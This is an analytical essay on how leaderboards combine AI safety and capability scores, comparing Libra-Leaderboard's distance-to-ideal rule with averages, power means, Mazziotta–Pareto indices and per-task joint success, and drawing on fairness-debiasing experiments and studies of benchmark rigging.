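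One task is to read a short biography and predict the person's profession. A classifier may recognise male surgeons more often than female ones, because most surgeons in its training data are men. Researchers have several methods for reducing such gaps. In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict the person's group from the classifier's internal representation of the text, and training rewards the classifier when that prediction is wrong. Researchers can adjust the strength of this reward. A stronger reward usually makes the classifier fairer but less accurate, so one method produces a series of models, from accurate and biased to fair and inaccurate.

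Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, compared such methods by "distance to the optimal" (DTO), citing Salukvadze as a source. They plotted accuracy against fairness and measured the straight-line distance from each model to the ideal point. A lower DTO is better, and they don't divide the distance by √2 as LibrAI does.

They calculated fairness with a similar formula. For each class, they added up how far each group's recognition rate was from the overall rate. They then took the root mean square of these sums over all classes and subtracted it from 1, so large gaps in a few professions lower the score more than the same total gap spread over many. LibrAI's safety score is an average of dataset results and has no such penalty.

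In one of their experiments, a classifier had to label tweets as positive or negative. Some tweets were in a style close to African American English and others were closer to Standard American English. The table shows an ordinary classifier and two debiasing methods, with accuracy loss limited to 5%. FairBatch changes the mix of training examples during training, and A-DADV is an adversarial method that the team developed.

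| | Accuracy (%) | Fairness (%) | Simple average | Distance from (100, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 72.3 | 61.2 | 66.7 | 47.7 |
| FairBatch | 74.2 | 90.5 | 82.3 | 27.5 |
| A-DADV | 72.4 | 95.9 | 84.1 | 27.9 |

Distance to the ideal point puts FairBatch 0.4 ahead of A-DADV, the team's own method. An average would have put A-DADV first by 1.8 points, since it is 5.4 points fairer and only 1.8 points less accurate. FairBatch comes first on distance because accuracy is much further from 100 than fairness is, and the accuracy shortfall makes up 88% of FairBatch's squared distance. However, accuracy and fairness varied by about a point between training runs, so the two methods are practically tied on distance.

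The example also shows that the distance rule favors gains on the metric with the lower ceiling. None of the methods got much above 74% accuracy on the tweets, perhaps because some tweets are hard to classify. The rule counts the missing 26 points as distance from the ideal, so it rewards a small gain in accuracy more than a larger gain in fairness. The same could happen on a leaderboard whose capability benchmarks are much harder than its safety tests.

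### Four methods and seven ways to pick a winner

*Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) defended distance to the ideal point because a Pareto improvement always shortens it, so no other model can beat the model with the shortest distance on both measures. Its main weakness, the paper pointed out, is that it scores a single model. A debiasing method produces a series of models, and somebody has to choose which one represents the method before measuring its distance.

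They tested how much this choice matters on BIOS, a dataset of about 396,000 biographies from 28 professions. They divided people into four groups by gender and by whether their home country was wealthy, and compared four debiasing methods. INLP repeatedly removes information about a person's group from the text representation. ADV is the standard adversarial method, DADV uses several adversaries trained to use different clues, and A-ADV also gives the adversary the correct profession.

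For each method, the researchers then used each of seven criteria to choose one model, based on a development set of biographies. They measured the chosen models' distance from the ideal on a separate test set. An ordinary classifier scored about 82% on accuracy and 58% on fairness. In the table, lower numbers are better, and the best result in each row is in bold.

| How the model was chosen | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV |
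|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest distance | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |
| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest accuracy, with fairness up by at least 5% | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | **39.5** |
| Highest accuracy, with fairness up by at least 10% | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | **39.0** |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness, with accuracy down by at most 5% | 41.9 | 41.2 | **40.4** | 43.8 |
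| Highest fairness, with accuracy down by at most 10% | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |

All four methods win at least once, with A-ADV winning three times, DADV twice, and INLP and ADV once each. The formula, data and methods are the same in every row, so the changes come entirely from which model represents each method. A researcher who wanted to show that a particular method was best could find a selection criterion that ranked it first. Some of the wins are narrow, though. ADV wins its row by 0.7, and the accuracy and fairness of some of the chosen models varied by five points or more between training runs. Larger differences, such as A-ADV's move from first place at 36.9 to third at 62.1, are harder to dismiss.

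The row for highest fairness also contains a useless model, an INLP model with perfect fairness and 29.8% accuracy. Professors make up about 30% of the training biographies, so a classifier that answered "professor" for everybody would get about the same result. It would treat all groups equally, just as a chatbot that refuses everything is safe. A simple average gives this model 64.9, slightly above the 64.4 for another INLP model with 53.8% accuracy and 75.0% fairness. Their distances from the ideal point are 70.2 and 52.6, which puts the more useful model well ahead. In this case the penalty for unevenness works as LibrAI intends.

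Han and colleagues proposed measuring a method's whole series of models, which avoids having to choose one. On a chart of accuracy against fairness, the method's best models form a curve, each with the highest fairness available at its level of accuracy. A model's distance is the length of a line from the ideal point to that model. Moving the line from one end of the curve to the other sweeps out the area between the curve and the ideal point. The smaller this area, the better the method and the larger the area under the curve, which is the figure they report. DADV scores highest, at 44.5, followed by A-ADV at 44.0, ADV at 43.6 and INLP at 39.8.

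A-ADV produced the single model nearest the ideal, while DADV did slightly better over the whole range of settings. Someone who needs one classifier may reasonably care only about the first result. The area under the curve also includes settings that nobody would use, such as the classifier that seems to call everyone a professor, so the team suggested counting only the part of the curve above an acceptable level, for example an accuracy of 0.49. The user has to set that threshold. The user also has to supply any preference between accuracy and fairness, because the distance formula weights the two equally. The team also proved that moving the ideal point to a higher accuracy favours more accurate models.

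Libra-Leaderboard has a similar limitation, because it shows each language model as one point although a released model's behaviour depends on its settings. A company can instruct the model to be cautious or add a filter that blocks suspicious requests. Stricter settings may make it safer but also make it refuse more harmless requests, and looser ones may do the opposite. Two models with the same distance score could respond very differently to stricter settings, and a company choosing a model for a children's app would want to know which one stays useful. To find out, LibrAI would have to test each model several times with different safeguards and plot the results as a curve, which would cost several times as much.

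## Does the distance score push developers toward balanced models?

Li and colleagues write that their distance score "incentivizes models to achieve a balance", because raising one metric alone improves the score less than raising both. Readers can check the effect on the score with arithmetic, but the incentive also depends on developers caring enough about the leaderboard to change what they build.

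### What a point of safety is worth

Two models tie under the distance score when their squared shortfalls add up to the same total. Suppose a developer raises safety a little and lets capability slip just enough to leave the score unchanged. With safety s and capability c, a small gain Δs takes about 2(1 − s)Δs off the squared safety shortfall, and a small loss Δc adds about 2(1 − c)Δc to the squared capability shortfall. The score stays the same when these amounts are equal, so:

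Δc / Δs = (1 − s) / (1 − c)

One point of safety (0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1) therefore counts as much as (1 − s)/(1 − c) points of capability, whereas under the simple average it always counts as much as one point.

For model P, at (0.65, 0.95), this gives the sevenfold rate mentioned earlier. That rate holds only for small changes, because the shortfalls change along with the scores. If P's developer raised safety to 0.75 and let capability fall to 0.75, the distance score would stay at 0.75, so on average each point of safety gained would make up for only two points of capability lost.

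All ten models in *EvalSafetyGap* score higher on capability than on safety. For scores in their ranges, a point of safety would improve the distance score between 1.6 and 7 times as much as a point of capability, so a developer trying to improve its distance score would have a strong reason to work on safety.

Li and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their conclusion. Raising P's safety by two points adds 0.014 to its distance score, while raising safety and capability by one point each adds only 0.008. Splitting the effort adds more only for models that are already close to balanced, and the difference is tiny. For model Q, at (0.77, 0.77), splitting adds 0.0100, compared with 0.0098 for putting both points into one metric. The distance score pushes lopsided models toward balance because it rises more when developers improve the weaker metric alone than when they split the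 effort.

### When safety is the higher score

When capability is the weaker metric, the distance score rewards safety gains less than capability gains. A model with a safety score of 0.90 and a capability score of 0.40 has shortfalls of 0.10 and 0.60, so a one-point gain in safety improves its distance score only about a sixth as much as a one-point gain in capability.

If this model's safety falls from 0.90 to 0.80, its squared safety shortfall rises from 0.01 to 0.04. To keep the score the same, its squared capability shortfall has to fall from 0.36 to 0.33, which means raising capability from 0.40 to about 0.426. A gain of about 2.6 points in capability therefore offsets a ten-point loss in safety, whereas averaging would require a ten-point gain.

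The developer could go much further and move the model from (0.90, 0.40) to (0.57, 0.57), losing 33 points of safety and gaining 17 of capability. The distance score would barely change. The model would be perfectly balanced, but it would fail 43% of its safety tests instead of 10%, and its average would drop from 0.65 to 0.57.

The distance score therefore penalizes a loss of safety less than the average does whenever safety is the higher score. This is probably not rare. Libra-Leaderboard's capability axis starts far below its safety axis, so the least capable models likely score much higher on safety than on capability, and their developers would gain most from working on capability. A larger weight on safety would increase the capability gain needed to offset a lost point of safety in these models, but that amount would still depend on which score was lower.

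Closing the gap between capability and safety doesn't by itself raise the score. If P's developer cut capability to 0.65, the gap would disappear, but the score would fall from 0.75 to 0.65.

### Six properties and the quickest path

Mishra and Nathan argued for the distance rule by listing six properties (MANUSH, from their initials) that a good index should have. The table restates these properties in terms of safety and capability and shows which rules have each one.

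| Property | Meaning | Simple average | Geometric mean | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Raising one score and leaving the other alone raises the composite | Yes | Yes, unless the other score is zero | Yes |
| Anonymity | Swapping the two scores leaves the composite unchanged | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Normalisation | Zero on everything gives 0, and a perfect result on everything gives 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
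| Uniformity | At the same average, a wider gap gives a lower composite | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shortfall sensitivity | On the quickest path to a higher composite, the weaker metric improves at least in proportion to its shortfall | No | No | Only just |
| Hiatus sensitivity to level | The same gap costs more when the average is higher | No | No | Yes |

Shortfall sensitivity is most directly relevant to what developers would do. Mishra and Nathan define the quickest path to a given composite score as the one with the shortest straight-line distance on the chart. For example, they want a country with shortfalls of 0.9 in health, 0.3 in education and 0.1 in income to put at least three times as much emphasis on health as on education, and at least three times as much on education as on income.

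Under the simple average, the quickest path improves every metric by the same amount. P would move from (0.65, 0.95) to (0.70, 1.00) and still have a gap of 0.30 between the two scores. Under the geometric mean, the quickest path improves each metric in inverse proportion to its current score, so P would start by gaining about 1.5 points of safety for each point of capability.

The quickest way to raise the distance score is to move in a straight line to the ideal point. On this path, P would gain seven points of safety for each point of capability. Halfway along, at (0.825, 0.975), both shortfalls and the gap between the scores have halved, and the distance score is 0.875. P's safety score stays below its capability score until both are perfect. The gap shrinks only in proportion to P's distance from the ideal point, which is why Mishra and Nathan say that the distance score satisfies shortfall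 sensitivity "weakly".

A larger exponent α in the family of formulas would push developers harder toward balanced models. At α = 3, P's path starts with 49 points of safety for each point of capability. As α goes to infinity, all the effort goes into safety until safety reaches 0.95.

Mishra and Nathan also state a theorem that an index has all six properties if and only if it belongs to their family with α of at least 2. The "only if" half is wrong, because averaging the scores for α = 2 and α = 3 gives an index that has all six properties but isn't in the family. The six properties do rule out the simple average and the geometric mean, but many other formulas satisfy them. Anyone who thinks safety matters more than capability would also reject one of the six, anonymity, which requires treating the two scores alike.

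### When one kind of improvement costs more

The quickest path is based on the assumption that a point of safety and a point of capability are equally hard to gain. If a point of safety instead takes k times as much effort, a developer gets the best return under the distance score by working on safety as long as (1 − s)/(1 − c) is greater than k. Under the average, the developer gets the best return by working on whichever takes less effort per point.

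P's developer would aim for equal safety and capability scores only if both cost the same to improve. If safety costs three times as much, the developer would raise safety from 0.65 to 0.85, where its shortfall is three times the capability shortfall, and then improve both while keeping that ratio. If safety costs ten times as much, the developer would improve capability first, even though P is already far stronger there.

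Companies also differ in how much they gain from investing in a given capability. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) presents a model in which developers divide their investment between several capabilities to win head-to-head comparisons. In one example, two developers compete on two equally weighted capabilities, and each gets four times as much out of investing in its own speciality as its rival would. The outcome is stable when each invests only in its speciality, even though the same judge evaluates both.

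The contest adds up win rates, with no penalty for unevenness. The distance score would reward developers more for improving the neglected capability. But if each point of improvement had a constant cost, four times higher for one capability than for the other, a developer would still settle where the shortfall in the costlier capability was four times as large.

### Which version of a model each rule selects

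Varying the strength of safety training can produce a series of model versions that trade capability for safety, like the classifiers in the research on bias. The best versions form a curve on the chart, and the ranking rule determines which of them is worth releasing.

The table shows two invented series of five versions, ordered from light to heavy safety training. The curve bulges toward the ideal point in the first series and bends inward in the second, so the middle versions of the second lose a lot on one metric for a modest gain on the other. Bold marks the highest score in each column.

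| Version | Outward curve (safety, capability) | Average | Distance score | Inward curve (safety, capability) | Average | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.95) | 0.725 | 0.645 | (0.50, 0.95) | **0.725** | 0.645 |
| 2 | (0.60, 0.92) | 0.760 | 0.712 | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.700 | 0.684 |
| 3 | (0.67, 0.86) | **0.765** | 0.747 | (0.70, 0.69) | 0.695 | **0.695** |
| 4 | (0.73, 0.79) | 0.760 | **0.758** | (0.80, 0.59) | 0.695 | 0.677 |
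| 5 | (0.80, 0.68) | 0.740 | 0.733 | (0.95, 0.47) | 0.710 | 0.624 |

On the outward curve, the version with the best distance score is next to the one with the highest average, and is six points safer and seven points less capable. On the inward curve, the least safe version has the highest average, while version 3 has the best distance score but ties for the lowest average.

No choice of weights makes the average rank version 2, 3 or 4 first. Version 1 comes first with up to about 52% of the weight on safety, and version 5 comes first above that. A tiny change in the weight near that threshold therefore moves the top-ranked version's safety score from 0.50 to 0.95.

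The model a scoring rule ranks highest is the point where the rule's line of equal score first touches the trade-off curve as the line slides from the ideal point toward the curve and the score falls. An average has straight lines of equal score, and changing the weights only tilts them, so on a curve that bends inward they touch one of the ends before they reach the middle. Weighted sums can select every part of a trade-off curve only when the curve bulges outward. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) gave a geometrical argument for this limit, which engineers already knew about.

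The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) gives the example of enclosing a large rectangular area with little fencing. Squares are the best shape, and a square of any size is a reasonable compromise between area and fencing. With equal weights on both, setting the derivative of the weighted score to zero gives a square with sides of length 2. But this square has the worst score of all squares, and the score improves as the square gets smaller or larger, so the weights favour extremes.

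The same thing can happen on a leaderboard, which ranks a finite list of models rather than a smooth curve. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a language-model interface for problems with several goals, calls an option "unsupported" if no set of weights would select it, even though no other option beats it on every goal. Suppose a leaderboard lists P, Q and a very safe model at (0.95, 0.55). The average puts Q ahead of P only if safety has at least 60% of the weight, and ahead of the very safe model only if safety has at most 55%. So no weighted average can put Q first, but the distance score does.

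The distance score can select models inside a dent because its lines of equal score also bend inward, but it can't do this for every dent. If versions 2, 3 and 4 on the inward curve were each 0.07 worse on both metrics, version 1 would have the highest distance score too. *A note on weighted criteria methods for compromise solutions in multi-objective optimization* (1996) considers more general formulas that avoid the weakness of linear weights. Raising α is one way to select models in deeper dents. Ranking models by their worse score would also still put version 3 first in this case.

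How much this matters for AI depends on the shape of real trade-off curves, which Libra-Leaderboard's single point for each model can't show.

### Raising the score without building a better model

A developer can also raise its model's scores without improving the model much. The distance score makes some of these shortcuts more attractive than averaging does. Suppose P's developer adds a crude filter that blocks many requests, raising safety by ten points and lowering capability by ten. The average stays at 0.80, but the distance score rises from 0.75 to 0.79. Whether users are better off depends on what the filter blocks.

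Another shortcut is to test many versions and publish only the luckiest result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, had an undisclosed policy that let a few favoured companies do this in private. Under the distance score, luck on the weaker metric affects the composite most. A one-point error in P's safety score moves its composite by about 0.7 points, and a one-point error in capability moves it by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for either under the average. If errors on the two metrics are independent and equally large, luck has the same total effect on P's composite under both rules, but under the distance score nearly all of that effect would come from the safety tests.

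The most direct shortcut to a higher rank is to train on the test questions. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculate how many datasets a developer would have to train on to put a given model first in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* They compare this to bribing voters in an election, with each dataset as a voter and each model as a candidate.

Under a simple average, the total number of points a model must gain to catch the leader is the gap between their averages multiplied by the number of datasets. The developer can sort the datasets by how much the model could gain on each, then train on them from the top of the list until the gains cover that total.

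Gordienko and colleagues applied this to two real leaderboards, assuming that training on a dataset raises the model's score on it to 1 and changes nothing else. They also tested other rules, including the mean win rate, which is the share of models that a model matches or beats on each dataset, averaged over the datasets. The table shows how many datasets the median model would need.

| Rule | MMLU (57 school and professional subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 reasoning tasks, 4,507 models) |
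|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority (beating each rival on at least half the datasets) | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The mean win rate was the hardest to rig on both leaderboards, and the simple average was the easiest on MMLU. These results describe typical models, and some models need far fewer datasets to reach first place. On MMLU, 14% of models could do so under the average by training on five subjects or fewer, although with only 22 models the confidence interval runs from 0% to 32%. Gordienko and colleagues note that their assumptions favour developers who cheat, since leaked data may bring smaller gains in practice and can make a model worse at other tasks.

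They don't analyse the distance score, but their procedure is easy to adapt to it. If a publisher applied the distance formula to all the datasets at once, a model would have to reduce its total squared shortfall to the leader's to match it. When training raises the model's score on a dataset to 1, the most efficient plan is still to start with the datasets where the model scores worst.

If the leader scores the same on every dataset, rigging the distance score takes at least as many datasets as rigging the average. The leader's distance score equals its average, and no model's distance score is above its own average, so any plan that beats the leader on distance also beats it on the average. For example, suppose the leader scores 0.80 on each of 57 datasets, a challenger scores 0.70 on each, and training on a dataset raises the challenger's score there to 1. The challenger would need to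 train on 19 datasets to catch up under the average and 32 under the distance score, which penalises the uneven scores this training produces.

The answer changes again on Libra-Leaderboard because it averages scores over its 57 safety datasets before the last step. The next table assumes that the challenger has the same score on every safety dataset and trains only on those datasets.

| Challenger | Leader | Datasets needed under the average | Datasets needed under the distance score |
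|---|---|---|---|
| (0.65, 0.95) | (0.85, 0.85) | 17 | 24 |
| (0.60, 0.90) | (0.65, 0.95) | 15 | 9 |

The distance score makes it harder to overtake the balanced leader. When the leader is as lopsided as P, cheating on safety becomes much easier, because each point of safety raises the challenger's score more than it would under the average. The distance score therefore protects a ranking best when the top model is balanced.

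### Do developers respond to ranking rules?

Li and colleagues don't test whether their formula changes what developers do, and neither do the 2025 and 2026 studies described here, though some examine related questions.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* offers the clearest sign that companies adapt to the rules of a ranking, since some used the chance to test in private. It warns that companies may be fitting their models to the Arena instead of improving them generally. But this shows a response to the rules for entering models, not to the formula for combining scores.

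Raman and colleagues studied LMArena's ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 in eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. When a company released a new top model, it tended to improve most in the categories where its old one had been furthest behind the best rival. A gap that was 10 points larger went with 4.8 points more improvement, and the relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 companies with enough releases to study. Some of this could be due to chance, because when a model's rating is unluckily low, its successor will tend to look better. Raman and colleagues corrected for this and found it explained only a small part of the pattern.

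Companies also kept some of their particular strengths and weaknesses. In 29 of 104 combinations of company and category, the company's models were either above the level its overall strength would predict in every quarter or below it in every quarter. Anthropic's models, for instance, were consistently weaker in English than their other ratings would suggest. Raman and colleagues say their data don't establish that evaluation caused any of this.

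This result makes it harder to test whether Libra-Leaderboard's distance score pushes developers toward balanced models. Companies were already catching up in their weak areas on a leaderboard with no distance formula, so if models on Libra-Leaderboard became more balanced over time, the formula might not be the cause. However, none of the other leaderboard's eight categories measures safety, and companies may not catch up in safety the same way.

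The closest test of optimising against a distance rule comes from model training. In *MatrixReward*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the small language model Qwen3-8B to give better answers to open-ended questions. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and a second model compared every pair on three to five criteria. This gave each answer a win rate on each criterion, and the researchers had to combine these into a single reward.

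One study trained a model on win rates combined with a version of TOPSIS, whose two reference points were the best and worst results in each group of answers. The model averaged 63.02 out of 100 on four benchmarks, compared with 59.83 for a model trained on a weighted average of the same win rates. In one group of eight answers, the two methods ranked two answers in opposite order because the average let a strong result on one criterion cancel a weak one on another.

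This is encouraging for distance rules, but the ideal point in *MatrixReward* changes with each group, unlike Libra-Leaderboard's. When Shen and colleagues fixed the reference points at the highest possible win rates and at zero, the result was 60.81, keeping only about a third of the advantage over averaging. They also measured the overall quality of the answers, not how even they were across the criteria. A reward also affects a model at every training step, whereas a leaderboard affects it only if someone at the company acts on the ranking.

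A leaderboard that changed its formula while it was running would allow a better test, because researchers could compare what developers did before and after. Gordienko and colleagues mention that HELM originally ranked models by mean win rate, but its 2025 capability leaderboard uses the mean score. They report that HELM switched because win rates depend on which other models are in the table and can change with tiny differences in scores, but they don't report whether developers changed anything in response.

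## How do other rules that penalise uneven scores compare?

The distance score is one of several formulas that give a model with uneven scores less than its average. It uses how far each score falls short of the ideal, whereas most of the alternatives use how far each score is from zero. This difference hardly matters for models in the middle of the scale, but it can reverse the order of very strong or very weak ones.

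### Multiplying instead of adding

The simplest alternative is the product, s × c. Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025) used it in *SAGE* to compare seven models. In conversations of up to seven turns, simulated users with 32 different personalities tried to draw each model into sexual content, misinformation or violence. The safety score was the share of conversations with no harmful reply, and the usefulness score was the share in which the model didn't refuse to engage. GPT-4o had the highest product, at 78%. The Llama 2 models were the safest family but refused in about half of their conversations, so Llama-2-7b had the lowest product, at 44%. Jindal and colleagues add that such a model might still suit an application for children.

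A product is hard to read as a grade, since model Q scores 0.77 on both metrics but gets only 0.59. The square root of the product, the geometric mean √(s × c), always ranks models in the same order as the product but gives Q 0.77. Model P, at (0.65, 0.95), gets 0.786 and stays ahead of Q.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) compares averaging with the geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them, using two countries measured on four indicators. One country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Raising one of the first country's low scores from 1 to 2 increases its geometric mean by 19%, while raising one of the second country's scores from 6 to 7 increases its geometric mean by 4%. The handbook concludes that the geometric mean gives countries a stronger reason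 than averaging does to work on their weakest areas.

The geometric mean can be too harsh, because a single zero makes the whole score zero. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B gets a composite of 0 out of 100. Because the study uses min–max scaling, coming last on one sub-score is enough to produce that result. The geometric mean also gives models at (0, 1) and (0, 0) the same score.

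Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*, score ten language models on stereotyping by multiplying two factors. The first is the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a sensible continuation of a text to an irrelevant one. The second depends on how often the model prefers a stereotype to its opposite, and is highest when the two are equally likely. A model that always recognises sensible text but picks the stereotype 75% of the time scores 50 out of 100. A model that guesses at random also scores 50, because its lack of bias makes up for picking irrelevant text half the time.

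### The harmonic mean and the minimum

The harmonic mean is 2sc / (s + c). *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses it to combine safety with compliance, which is 100 minus the percentage of harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses. The paper's reason is that a high value on one metric can't hide a low value on the other. That is largely right, because the harmonic mean is never more than twice the lower score. But the paper overstates the case when it says that the composite stays high only if all the components are balanced. For example, P's harmonic mean is 0.772, just above Q's 0.770.

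The minimum, meaning the lower of the two scores, allows no compensation, so it doesn't reward progress on the higher score. A model that improves from (0.25, 0.25) to (0.25, 1.00) still scores 0.25.

AI evaluations often use minimums when the worst case matters. Han and colleagues note that some research teams studying biased classifiers report the score of the worst-served group of people. Benchmarks for AI agents apply the same idea to repeated attempts. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure that counts a task only if the lowest result over several runs is a success. Its agents browse business websites, where even one failure in three attempts could be unacceptable.

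The geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum all belong to one family, the power means:

((sʳ + cʳ) / 2)^(1/r)

An exponent r of 1 gives the simple average, and −1 gives the harmonic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as r approaches 0, and the minimum as r falls toward minus infinity. Han and colleagues cite a toxic-comment detection competition that used −5 to combine results for different groups of people. P falls behind Q once r is below about −1.14, and at −5 it would score 0.73.

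The distance score applies a power mean with an exponent of 2 to the shortfalls. Applying the same exponent to the scores themselves gives the root mean square, which rewards unevenness. Han and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the exponent based on whether a high number is good or bad. Larger exponents emphasise the worst results when the numbers measure failures, and smaller ones do so when they measure successes.

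### An average minus a penalty for spread

Matteo Mazziotta and Adriano Pareto, of Italy's national statistics institute, developed an index that makes the penalty explicit. Mazziotta and Pareto (2015), in *Comparing Two Non-Compensatory Composite Indices to Measure Changes over Time*, start from the average and subtract a term that grows with the spread:

index = mean − SD² / mean

P's standard deviation (SD) is 0.15, so its penalty is 0.0225 / 0.80, or 0.028, and its index is 0.772.

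That equals P's harmonic mean, and the two formulas agree exactly for any pair of scores. With two metrics, the squared mean minus the squared SD equals s × c, and dividing by the mean gives the harmonic mean. The formulas differ only when there are three or more metrics.

Mazziotta and Pareto, however, convert each indicator to a scale on which values fall roughly between 70 and 130. If 0 becomes 70 and 1 becomes 130, P's scores become 109 and 127, and its penalty, converted back to the 0-to-1 scale, is 0.011 instead of 0.028. Since the formula divides by the mean, adding the same amount to every score weakens the penalty. None of the AI rankings described here uses this index, and a publisher that adopted it would need to choose the scale carefully.

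The index comes from work on measuring well-being in Italy. In an example with five indicators for 2004, Umbria ranks 9th out of 21 regions by the average, 10th by the index and 20th by the minimum. It ranks so low by the minimum because its greenhouse gas emissions per person were among the highest in the country, and the minimum ignores the other four indicators.

Another formula in the same study takes the mean and subtracts a chosen fraction of the distance between the mean and the lowest score. With a fraction of one half, P scores 0.725 and falls behind Q, as it would with any fraction above one fifth. The penalty is proportional to the gap between the two scores, so it also applies to gaps that may be measurement noise. For a model with an average of 0.80 and a gap of 0.02, it subtracts 0.005, about twenty times as much as the distance score does.

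### The rules side by side

The table adds two weak models, one lopsided at (0.05, 0.60) and one balanced at (0.25, 0.25). Bold marks the higher score in each pair.

| Rule | P (0.65, 0.95) | Q (0.77, 0.77) | Weak and lopsided (0.05, 0.60) | Weak and balanced (0.25, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | **0.800** | 0.770 | **0.325** | 0.250 |
| Product | **0.618** | 0.593 | 0.030 | **0.063** |
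| Geometric mean | **0.786** | 0.770 | 0.173 | **0.250** |
| Harmonic mean | **0.772** | 0.770 | 0.092 | **0.250** |
| Mazziotta–Pareto index, 0 to 1 scale | **0.772** | 0.770 | 0.092 | **0.250** |
| Mazziotta–Pareto index, 70 to 130 scale | **117.3** | 116.2 | **86.5** | 85.0 |
| Distance score | 0.750 | **0.770** | **0.271** | 0.250 |
| Mean minus half the distance to the minimum | 0.725 | **0.770** | 0.188 | **0.250** |
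| Minimum | 0.650 | **0.770** | 0.050 | **0.250** |

Only the distance score ranks the balanced model higher at the top and the lopsided one higher at the bottom. The product, the geometric mean and the harmonic mean do the reverse.

Mazziotta and Pareto (2020), in *Composite Indices Construction*, suggest publishing a range for each item, from its minimum to its average, instead of a single number. Q's range is the single point 0.77, which lies inside P's range of 0.65 to 0.80, so their order depends on how much compensation the publisher allows. If one range lies entirely above another, every rule that gives a result between the minimum and the average produces the same order. These rules include the distance score and the power means with exponents of 1 or less. In Mazziotta and Pareto's data on Italian regions, Calabria's range is just above Sicily's, so Calabria ranks higher under all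 of these rules.

### Why the order turns round at the bottom

A safety score of 0.05 is a fifth of 0.25, so the difference between them has a large effect on the geometric mean. The distance score uses shortfalls from the ideal, which are relatively close for the same scores, at 0.95 and 0.75. In the distance score, the lopsided model's smaller capability shortfall, 0.40 against 0.75, therefore more than makes up for its larger safety shortfall.

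A model with a safety score of 0.05 needs a capability score of about 0.53 to match, on distance, a model that scores 0.25 on both. To match it on the geometric mean, it would need 0.0625 / 0.05 = 1.25, which is above the maximum score of 1. On the harmonic mean, even perfect capability would bring it to only 0.095, compared with 0.25 for the other model.

If A is the average of the two scores and g is the gap between them, the geometric mean is √(A² − (g/2)²). When the gap is small, this is about g² / (8A) below the average. The distance score's penalty, g² / (8(1 − A)), has the same form with 1 − A in place of A. The harmonic mean's penalty is exactly g² / (4A), about twice the geometric mean's. The next table shows how much each rule takes off the average for a gap of 0.30.

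| Average of the two scores | Distance score | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.014 | 0.068 | 0.113 |
| 0.50 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.045 |
| 0.80 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 0.028 |

When a model's safety and capability scores are uneven and average 0.50 or less, their geometric mean is always lower than the distance score. Above 0.50, the distance score is lower unless the gap between the two scores is very large. For small gaps, the distance score penalises unevenness more than the harmonic mean does once the average is above about two thirds.

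In the extreme case, a model is fully capable and fully unsafe, at (0, 1). Its distance score is 0.293, which ranks it above a balanced model with 0.29 on both metrics. Its geometric mean is zero. A publisher worried about such a model could use the geometric mean or exclude models below a minimum safety score. The geometric mean would help little if the publisher mainly wants to separate leading models with uneven results, because P's geometric mean is only 0.014 below its average.

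Low scores occur in practice. The three agents that Levy and colleagues tested completed between 13% and 34% of their tasks, so on a hard benchmark the choice between the two rules can matter for the best systems available.

### Counting only tasks that were done safely

All of these formulas start from two overall scores. For AI agents, evaluators often use a measure that looks at each task before adding anything up. *ST-WebAgentBench* calls it completion under policy. It gives a task 1 if the agent completed it without breaking any rule and 0 otherwise, then averages over the tasks. In the notation of *HarmonyGuard* (2025), a study of agents that browse the web, the formula is:

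joint success = (C₁ × P₁ + C₂ × P₂ + … + C_N × P_N) / N

For each of N tasks, C is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if not, and P is 1 if it followed the security policy and 0 if not. On a single task, the product, geometric mean and minimum of C and P are all the same: 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. Joint success calculates this value for each task and then averages over the N tasks. Averaging C and P separately before combining them can give a different result.

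Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks:

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, no rule broken | 60 | 40 |
| Completed, rule broken | 0 | 20 |
| Not completed, no rule broken | 20 | 40 |
| Not completed, rule broken | 20 | 0 |

Both agents complete 60 of the 100 tasks and follow the rules on 80, so both score (0.80, 0.60). Any formula that uses only these two scores ranks them equally. But X's joint success is 60% and Y's is 40%, because X breaks rules only on tasks it fails, while Y breaks them on a third of the tasks it completes.

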